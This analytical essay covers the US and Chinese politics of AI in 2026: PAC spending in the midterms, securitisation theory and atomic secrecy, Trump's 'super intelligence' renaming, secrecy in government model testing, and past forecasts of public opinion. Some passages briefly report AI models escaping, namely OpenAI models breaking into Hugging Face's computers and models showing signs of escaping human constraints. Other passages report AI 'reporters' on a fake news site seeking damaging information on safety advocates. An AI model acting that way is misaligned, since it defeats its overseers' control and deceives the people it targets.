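In the last weeks of the campaign, other groups ran advertisements about AI. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $4 million against House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The advertisements attacked them for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years. The moratorium they voted for was one provision in a huge budget bill that nearly every House Republican supported.

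Tomorrow Together chose this subject because its own polls found that voters in the four districts were more worried about attempts to block state laws than about data centres. Those voters also trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives to account, by 7 to 10 points. A group that wants to campaign against the industry has an interest in such findings. At least two of the four Republicans lost, but Democrats were winning across the country, so the election results can't show how much the advertisements mattered.

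Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over AI. It spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and both lost. Voters in these races at least heard an argument about AI, which most of the networks' advertising did not offer.

### Who pays for the other side

Money also funds groups that seem to speak for the public. Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit, presented a mailing list as evidence of a "grassroots" movement, but it had built the list mostly through paid advertisements. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* adds that Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", even though its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion.

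The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of technology companies, accused Leading the Future and its affiliates of paying influencers without disclosing who was behind the money. Without that disclosure, viewers cannot allow for a sponsor's interests. One category of influencer in the campaign was "left-leaning female lifestyle and family", yet a Republican operative answered questions about it. The group also cited research linking the network to a fake news site whose AI "reporters" approached AI safety advocates for damaging information. People worried about AI risk pay for online videos too. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funds creators through a programme it advertises openly.

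Each side also dismisses the other's arguments by pointing to its funding. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. Vlasto had said in a statement quoted by The Verge Today that Bores was "bought and sold" by Anthropic, its investors and effective altruists.

A broader version of Vlasto's charge is that philanthropists created the concern about existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to research and advocacy on AI safety, and it funded a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics suspect that the foundation's grants and the company's interests support each other.

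The idea is much older than the money. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine whose purpose they had specified badly, and the statistician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines in 1965. Hinton was a famous researcher long before he started warning about AI. Most of the public's worries are about things these philanthropists did little to publicise, such as electricity bills. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, before Public First existed, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

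Philanthropy probably made concern about AI more influential in Washington, but it did not create that concern. Grants help explain why a congressional office had someone on staff who had studied loss of control, but not why residents of an Ohio town collected signatures against a data centre.

Either side may be right regardless of who funds it. Investors who expect to profit from AI may be correct that a badly written law would do harm, and a foundation can pay for sound research. The tobacco and oil cases suggest that a better test is whether the funders believe what they tell the public. Checking this usually requires internal documents, and in those cases most of them came out decades later.

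### What the spending changed

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its record is weak evidence that its money changed votes.

The evidence that money keeps politicians quiet is mixed. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator, told Birnbaum and Allison that Leading the Future spent over $1.4 million supporting his opponent, Jesse Jackson Jr., because Peters had proposed AI rules. He said this had a "chilling effect" on other legislators. But Peters later voted for outside audits of AI developers, and hundreds of candidates took a public position on AI or data centres. Politicians who decide to say nothing leave no record, however, so these examples can't show how many others were frightened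 off.

Money may also encourage candidates to praise AI. In January, Jackson published an article about how AI could help people who care for relatives, a new subject in his district. The network supported him afterwards, but he lost. Jace Yarbrough, a Republican in Texas, published a similar article in February, received $130,000 in support and won his runoff. Both men may have believed what they wrote, but other candidates could see that support had followed the articles.

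Candidates did not always agree with the groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, the Utah Democrat, called for federal "guardrails". The network may get more for its money in Congress, where it only has to stop bills. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

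The clearest change was in the arguments people used. Leading the Future's message about innovation and China resembles the argument about cost that the oil industry's planners wanted to stop relying on in 1998. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" did not persuade voters where persuasion was most needed. The spending also gave opponents a new argument that required no knowledge of AI. Greg Casar, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, responded to the Democrats' victory by promising to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Sherrod Brown, who lost his Senate seat in 2024 with the help of cryptocurrency money spent against him, won a seat again after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

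## How the language changes when governments take an issue over

A president can order people to use a term, while campaign groups can spend millions of dollars on a slogan that nobody repeats. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies, by executive order, to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Governments can also affect a debate in ways that companies and campaigners can't. They decide which agency is responsible for a technology, and people tend to see the technology as a business if that's a trade department and as a weapon if it's an intelligence agency. They can classify information, and anyone who reveals it then risks prison. And they can adopt a story about the technology as policy, so that diplomats and civil servants have to repeat it.

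### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked why governments treat some dangers as ordinary policy problems and others as emergencies. They called the change from the first to the second "securitisation", and it happens in four steps.

1. Someone with authority speaks, usually a political leader, an official or a general.
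2. The speaker claims that something people value, such as the nation, won't survive unless the government acts at once.
3. An audience accepts the claim. It may be the voters, but it may also be a legislature or a small group of officials.
4. The government then takes measures that people wouldn't normally tolerate, such as secrecy, limits on rights or decisions without debate.

If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the speaker has only made what the three call a "securitising move". The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. A government can securitise an imaginary danger or neglect a real one. Buzan and his colleagues usually preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue and bargain, and described security as "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics".

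Critics, including the political scientist Thierry Balzacq, say the theory is vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed. The problem is worst when the measures are secret, because voters can't accept or reject something they haven't heard of.

### Atomic secrets and Atoms for Peace

The American law on atomic energy followed these steps closely. In 1946 General Groves and his allies in Congress warned that spies would give the Soviet Union the bomb, and Congress accepted the argument after the Canadian spy case.

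The Atomic Energy Act created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Under this law an idea was secret as soon as somebody had it, even a scientist who had never worked for the government, whereas most secrecy rules protect documents that an official has stamped. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

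These emergency rules became permanent. In March 1979 the government used a later version of them to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information.

By 1953 secrecy had left Americans with little official information about the quickly growing danger of nuclear war. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers drafted a speech describing plainly what such a war could do, but he found the drafts too frightening and wanted to offer some hope. On 8 December 1953 he proposed to the United Nations that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

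A campaign called Atoms for Peace followed. American officials sent exhibitions around the world, and in 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and gave them access to some restricted data. Walt Disney made a television film, *Our Friend the Atom*. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

The best evidence that the campaign changed opinion comes from Japan. In March 1954 fallout from an American bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Starting in November 1955, American officials and the *Yomiuri* newspaper put on an exhibition about the peaceful atom in Tokyo and later in other cities, including Hiroshima. Historian Peter Kuznick's *Japan's Nuclear History in Perspective* (2011) cites figures showing that the share of Japanese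 who associated "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70 percent in 1956 to 30 percent in 1958.

That is a big change in two years, but nobody compared people who had seen the exhibition with people who hadn't. Japanese politicians and the *Yomiuri*'s owner were also promoting nuclear power, and memories of the fishing boat were fading. Kuznick also cites an American survey from April 1956, after the exhibition had opened, in which 60 percent of Japanese expected atomic energy to be more of a curse than a blessing.

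In the United States the evidence is weaker. A 1956 Gallup poll found that 69 percent of Americans wouldn't be afraid to have an atomic power plant in their community, but one poll taken after Eisenhower's speech can't show that it changed anything. American newspapers had been predicting atomic cars and cheap power since August 1945. Eisenhower probably strengthened a hopeful story that people already liked, and he backed it with reactors, research money and a new international agency.

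### Safety, security and innovation

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name in 2025.

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

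"Security" usually suggests an enemy, such as a hacker or a terrorist, while "safety" also covers accidents, including an AI system doing harm that nobody intended. An institute that officials see as a defence against enemies could therefore neglect the accidents that most worry people who fear losing control of AI. So far this doesn't seem to have happened. Both institutes went on testing companies' models, and the British one kept studying whether people could lose control of them. The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have given the American centre $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

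The new names may have protected this work from politicians who associated "AI safety" with their opponents. The change mainly disadvantaged people worried about discrimination by AI systems, because the British government had publicly told its main AI testing body to concentrate on something else.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He was instead concerned that the United States might lose its lead over China.

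On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told the audience over the speakerphone, but he also said "we have to be a little bit careful" (International Business Times, *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*). That day Trump also responded online to a new essay in which Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

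The following weekend, Trump asked his followers to vote on alternative names for AI. He withdrew "Supreme Intelligence", which he thought was losing because it reminded people of the Supreme Court, and offered "Superior" and "Extreme" instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*. He then announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September, saying it "sounds much better".

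In the same speech, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*, he said the people now warning that AI would kill everyone were "the very same people" who had made dire predictions about global warming. This comparison may matter more than the new name, because many Republicans had no settled view of AI risk but did have one about climate activists.

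Trump signed the renaming order a week later, hours after hosting nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the text, describes the order as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI, when 71 percent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms where it can avoid doing so, a clause quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

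The order didn't change the law. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, it defines "super intelligence" as the technologies that existing statutes call "artificial intelligence", and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until Congress acts, officials have to write "super intelligence" in their letters but use "artificial intelligence" when they apply a statute. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that this creates difficulties for organisations that have to follow AI rules.

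Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. When Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, they didn't mean chatbots, but Trump's definition includes them. When Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to explain in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he didn't mean it in the president's sense. If the official meaning catches on, people who want to ban systems far more capable than people will need a new term for them.

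The name could also work against Trump, because it is hard to call a technology "super" and then tell people that it could never get out of hand. He came close to admitting this on 4 December, when he said, "Sometimes it might be too super." Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order, even though Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". The public is unlikely to adopt the term if he can't get his own officials to use it.

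Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. That Friday, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" on AI, but he didn't want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Financial Express reports that he was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* also quotes him as saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation".

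Trump's language changed more than his position. He asked for a little care in both September and November, and throughout he put the race with China first and rejected international control. But he had mocked "guardrails" before, and now he was willing to discuss them with the other party, though he named no particular rule. The election is the obvious explanation, since he would soon need Democratic votes, but when he explained the defeat in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), he pointed first to his absence from the ballot and to candidates voters didn't like, and then to the war in Iran, gasoline prices and dislike of Israel.

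### Existential risk in a Chinese party journal

Xi Jinping visited the United States in late September, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the same name. China's state news agency called them an AI dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on the new name. That seems overstated, because the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording" (NDTV Profit, *China-US AI Talks*).

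China's leaders make language official partly through *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, which officials read to learn what they are supposed to think. On 16 November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI, under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even create major safety risks that threaten human survival ("威胁人类生存的重大安全风险").

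In July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's computers, the journal's website published a commentary that came close to this position. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the danger and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are projections of human behaviour, and concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. The November essay appeared in the journal itself, cited no sceptic, and stated the danger as its own view. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

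The warning is only one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to the failures of international rule-making and to inequality between countries, noting that a few rich ones have 87 percent of large AI models. The essay also serves Chinese foreign policy. It praises a new AI organisation based in Shanghai and blames "certain countries", plainly the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs. But China could have made all those complaints without mentioning human extinction, so the mention makes it more likely that at least some senior people in the Party take the risk seriously.

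Qing Yuan accuses these countries of "泛安全化", or stretching the idea of security to cover everything. The essay claims that human survival is under threat, which is the second of the steps Buzan and his colleagues describe, but it doesn't ask for emergency powers. It recommends that countries build trust on uncontroversial subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, before they try anything harder.

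Another difference, hidden by translation, is that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official can use it to talk about accidents, hackers and rival states without choosing among them. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is almost impossible to express in Chinese.

*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on 求是网, the journal's website, on 27 November. Chinese editors and researchers can now cite a Party journal if they want to discuss a loss of control over AI. This doesn't show what the Chinese public thinks, because people there can't freely publish the opposite view.

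### What Washington has kept secret

While Trump was calling fears of AI a hoax, his administration was already examining the most powerful models before their release. In May 2026 the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #167* that the White House wanted to see new models early and be able to veto their release. It had already blocked wider access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. In June Trump signed an order setting up a "voluntary" system through which the government could get access to models up to 30 days early.

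David Sacks, the investor who had advised Trump on AI, tried to stop that order. Transformer credits the order's revival to the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. With these officials behind it, the government treated AI as a problem of hacking and national security as well as an industry to promote.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details of how the voluntary system would work. He suspected it was building a system for licensing models. His suspicion gained support on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration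 was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

The public therefore can't find out what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat all companies alike. A company with friends in the White House might get easier treatment, and its rivals would struggle to prove it.

Companies keep secrets from the government too. The policy specialist Dave Kasten noted in June that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before officials knew about it. In 1946 the government owned the laboratories and already had the information it was classifying, but today it first has to get that information from private companies.

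In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their AI systems had found in encryption methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

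Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the NSA and two other government bodies issued a statement, and that eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The public did not get the evidence behind this advice.

There is a good reason to withhold a full explanation, which might help criminals read other people's messages before anyone repairs the weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the case for careful disclosure but argued in December against slowing the research. In her view, nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

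The table applies the four steps of securitisation to atomic secrecy and to three claims about AI.

| Claimed threat | Main speakers | Whether the audience accepted it | Unusual measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies steal the secret of the bomb (1946) | General Groves and his allies in Congress | Congress did | Information secret from birth, death penalty for some leaks |
| China wins the AI race | Trump, AI investors | Most voters still want stricter rules | Repeated attempts to override state laws |
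| AI helps attackers break into computers | Cybersecurity officials | The president did, and nobody asked the voters | Early access to models under classified rules |
| People lose control of AI | Researchers at AI companies, Sanders, *Qiushi* | Many voters think it likely, but few put it first | Proposed bans, none of them law |

Hacking is the least prominent of the three AI threats in speeches and advertisements, but it has led to the most unusual measures, for which officials had to persuade only the president.

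### Better informed or less open

A government that takes AI seriously can improve what everyone else knows by obtaining models that no university could examine and paying specialists to test them. Its interest also changes what people can say without sounding eccentric. In September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI, and invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to speak. A reporter who had thought extinction too strange a subject could now cover the meeting, as Bennett's idea that journalists follow the range of official opinion would predict.

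Officials who promote a technology have a reason to hide its faults, and secrecy lets them do it. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 its experts redid the estimate for the larger reactors that companies were planning and got a figure as high as 45,000, which the Commission didn't publish. The papers came out in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. They contained nothing useful to a spy, but they would have helped towns decide whether to accept a reactor.

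Even a well-meant secret can damage trust. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM design a national encryption standard, and neither would explain some of the design choices. Many cryptographers suspected that the agency had planted a weakness. In the 1990s they learned that those choices protected the cipher from a method of attack that the designers had kept secret. But the cryptographers had some reason for suspicion, because the agency had also favoured a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

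The debate risks becoming less open mainly because governments classify information. People who dislike the new name "super intelligence" can go on saying "AI", but they can't argue about a test whose contents are secret. Experts who get access to the contents usually have to promise not to discuss them, so the public hears from experts who can't share the facts and from other people who don't know them.

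How much this secrecy matters depends on what the government is hiding. Details of an unrepaired weakness in encryption would help an attacker directly, as the design of a bomb would. The rules for testing AI models are more like the Commission's accident estimates. Publishing what officials test for, what counts as failure and how often a company has failed would give an attacker little help and let the public judge whether the government is protecting people or only the industry. From January, Democratic committee chairs in Congress will be able to subpoena those rules.

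## Forecasts of the AI debate, and whether to seek attention

Some people want officials to write AI rules quietly, and others want a public fight over them. Both positions depend on a prediction about how voters will react. Forecasters have written down such predictions since 2021, and on the whole they have predicted the technology more accurately than the public's reaction to it.

### A story from 2021

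Fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a story about the next five years of AI, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote down what seemed most plausible for 2022, then assumed it had happened and moved on to 2023. He fully expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

The last chapter of *What 2026 looks like* describes a "memetic environment" that is "increasingly messed up". Political campaigns and governments train AI systems to write messages, measure how readers' opinions change, and adjust the messages accordingly. Most people spend their time in one of a few enormous filter bubbles, online spaces that mainly show them what their own side approves of. The internet has four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Rules against AI propaganda are patchy, and Western governments are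 "gears-locked" because their politicians live in the same bubbles.

When a reader asked why governments did so little about AI in the story, Kokotajlo replied that passing any rule would take a partisan fight. He thought the winners would address whichever issues had spread most widely in the latest news and would listen to famous experts instead of the right ones. He expected no important rules on AI safety by 2026.

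Kokotajlo told Clara Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had imagined religious conservatives building their own email service, payment system and social network, but no such separate internet exists in the West. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo suggested that conservatives had less reason to leave because technology companies had stopped favouring the left in their moderation. He also thought AI propaganda might be as effective as he had feared without anyone knowing, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That part of his forecast is therefore hard to check.

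His forecast about governments was more accurate. Congress had passed no AI safety law by December 2026, and the towns that voted on data centres were acting on the subject that had spread most widely. But California and New York passed safety laws for large developers, and the government showed it could still act when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Kokotajlo expected AI to change politics by writing political messages. He didn't expect voters to argue about AI itself, and his story doesn't mention local opposition to data centres or anger over electricity bills.

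His predictions about the technology were much better. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader scored 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024. Summed across the years, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Specific technical claims seemed more accurate to the reader than claims about society, but the scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

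### Sudden alarm and a party split

Soon after the 2024 US elections, people worried about existential risk discussed online whether polls about AI were informative. One of them argued that attitudes to chatbots are a poor guide to later attitudes to AI, because a chatbot responds only when prompted and has no lasting goals. This person thought opinion might change within weeks, as it had over COVID-19, once people lost jobs in large numbers or encountered an AI system that pursued goals of its own.

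Opinion has since slowly become more negative. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that by September, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view in October. These are signs of growing unease but not of panic. It is too early to judge the forecast, because it was about AI systems more independent than the ones most people use.

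The discussion also missed data centres. In May, two months before OpenAI's models escaped, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one locally, including 48 percent of all Americans who were strongly opposed. People did not need to encounter a machine with its own goals, or lose a job, to oppose a data centre.

A reply to the post predicted that agreement between the parties would collapse, with Republicans favouring faster AI development and Democrats favouring safety. It argued that AI would first replace office workers, many of whom vote Democratic, while Republican voters might benefit for some years. This has partly happened. The parties' leaders are moving in these directions, but prominent Republicans still attack AI companies and voters of both parties oppose data centres. The explanation has hardly been tested,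 since few people have lost jobs to AI.

The same person thought a backlash might never come, because voters in 2024 had seemed to mind rising prices more than unemployment, and AI might make goods cheaper. This was perceptive about voters, but in 2026 the price they connected with AI was that of electricity, which had gone up. This person also predicted that between 10 and 50 percent of the public would want to ban AI at any cost, but a range that wide would be hard to get wrong.

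### Forecasts of the midterms

Noah Daponte-Smith predicted that AI would be "background music" in the midterms. This was right for the country as a whole, since very few voters made AI their main issue, but it fit poorly in the dozens of towns that voted on ballot questions about data centres. He also told GZERO Media that voters would care about two things, data centres and protection for workers, and data centres turned out to matter far more. He suggested watching for a politician who would use AI to dominate a party, as Trump had used trade. Nobody had done so by December.

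In the same month, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that AI would become a key issue. They saw an opening for candidates of either party to campaign against AI's harms, and many did. They also thought that local resistance to data centres might become a national movement that divided Trump's coalition. The resistance spread, but Republican candidates joined it, which made it less useful for dividing Republicans. Sanders and Schneier overestimated the effect of Trump's December 2025 order too. They wrote that it had "neutered" the states' power to regulate AI, but Connecticut passed a broad AI law two months later.

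In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, made the more specific prediction that opposition to data centres would take the United States "by storm" and sway some of the 2026 elections. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this as partly right before the November results were in. The ballot measures have since confirmed the prediction about opposition. Whether it swayed elections is undecided, because Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't.

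### What forecasters expected the public to care about

The most precise forecasts concern Gallup's decades-old question about the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words, and Gallup counts how many mention computers or advancing technology.

Forecasters surveyed just before and early in 2025 overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, and underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey of 421 people, taken from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. About 0.4 percent of Americans named technology at the time of the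 survey. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same people expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

Some forecasters who guessed above 5 percent expected job losses and safety fears to sharply increase concern. Staff at Kokotajlo's current organisation did better than most on this question, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

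Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She again expected 2 percent to name technology as the most important problem, now in December 2026, and put a one in five chance on 7 percent or more. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1 percent in August and September 2026, the same as in December 2025, so her 2 percent forecast will probably turn out a little high.

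Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points, as they had in a recent poll, and gave a one in five chance that this lead would fall below minus 10. Her forecast looks wrong, because in the spring polling that Saunders cited, Democrats viewed AI unfavourably by 36 points and Republicans were evenly split. However, she had specified a poll with a similar method, and favourability isn't quite the same as optimism. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was mastering her test tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. But the public made AI a top concern no faster than she had expected, and perhaps more slowly.

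Gallup's question misses a lot of the change in how important people consider AI, because they usually name the economy, immigration or the government. Cotra would have preferred to know where AI ranks among all issues. In a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in April, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

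On the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 people have predicted the answer to Gallup's question for January 2028. Their estimate in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* is 11.7 percent, which would be close to immigration's recent 14 percent and a twelvefold rise in little more than a year. Forecasters who follow AI closely have overestimated this number before, so the estimate deserves some scepticism, although a wave of layoffs could push the actual figure well above it.

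| Forecast | Made | Verdict in December 2026 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI propaganda splits the Western internet (Kokotajlo) | August 2021 | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell | AI as a subject of politics |
| Governments make no important safety rules (Kokotajlo's reply) | 2021 | Right for Congress, wrong for states and the White House | Officials who can act without a new law |
| Opinion changes suddenly when AI does (online discussion) | Late 2024 | Undecided | Data centres |
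| Republicans favour speed, Democrats favour safety (online discussion) | Late 2024 | Partly borne out | Republican critics of AI companies |
| 2% name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025 (survey reported by Epoch AI) | Winter 2024–25 | Wrong, the figure was 0.6% | Concern that ranks below the top problem |
| Opposition to data centres spreads and sways elections (State of AI Report) | 2025 | First half borne out, second undecided | Candidates of both parties taking the same side |
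| 2% name technology as the top problem in December 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | Undecided, probably a little high | Concern that ranks below the top problem |
| Optimists outnumber pessimists by 4 points (Cotra) | January 2026 | Probably wrong | The backlash of 2026 |
| AI is "background music" (Daponte-Smith) | March 2026 | Borne out nationally | Towns that voted on data centres |
| AI becomes a key midterm issue (Sanders and Schneier) | March 2026 | Partly borne out | How little it weighed against prices |

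Only one forecaster in the table named data centres before 2026, and local fights over them had already begun by then. Anyone who planned a campaign in 2024 around job losses or a frightening AI system would have prepared for the wrong argument.

### Leicht's advice

Leicht thinks public attention makes AI policy unpredictable, because people connect AI with whatever else they are angry about. He therefore wants advocates to ask whether each policy needs public attention or would be harmed by it.

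He thinks large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs to AI could never pass quietly. Attention is also effective at blocking measures, such as the moratorium on state AI laws. But he thinks rules for the most advanced models need precision, because a slightly wrong rule could do more harm than no rule. A badly designed restriction on releasing models might lead companies to use their best systems only in-house, where the public would have less influence over them. He groups international treaties with these rules because negotiators need room to make concessions.

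He wants to keep those policies out of public view for as long as possible. The industry and its critics both fund campaign groups, and he suggests they use that money to persuade politicians to talk about something else while specialists work out a compromise. A politician who hasn't yet taken up AI has little at stake in it and can easily choose another subject.

Leicht advises preparing proposals early for issues that will become prominent anyway. He expects politicians to demand help for displaced workers, and expects some to want to pay for it by taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. He thinks raising corporate tax generally would be better policy and just as popular, so its supporters should explain it to those politicians now. He also thinks companies should prepare to admit that some people will lose their jobs, and offer generous but temporary support.

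Birkland's work on disasters supports this second piece of advice, because he found that events change policy most when an organised group has a proposal ready. But a proposal may not be enough. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill on outside audits in June 2026, before OpenAI's models escaped in July and the Anthropic researchers gave their warnings in September, yet Congress had not passed it by December. An election took up much of that time, so the bill may still pass.

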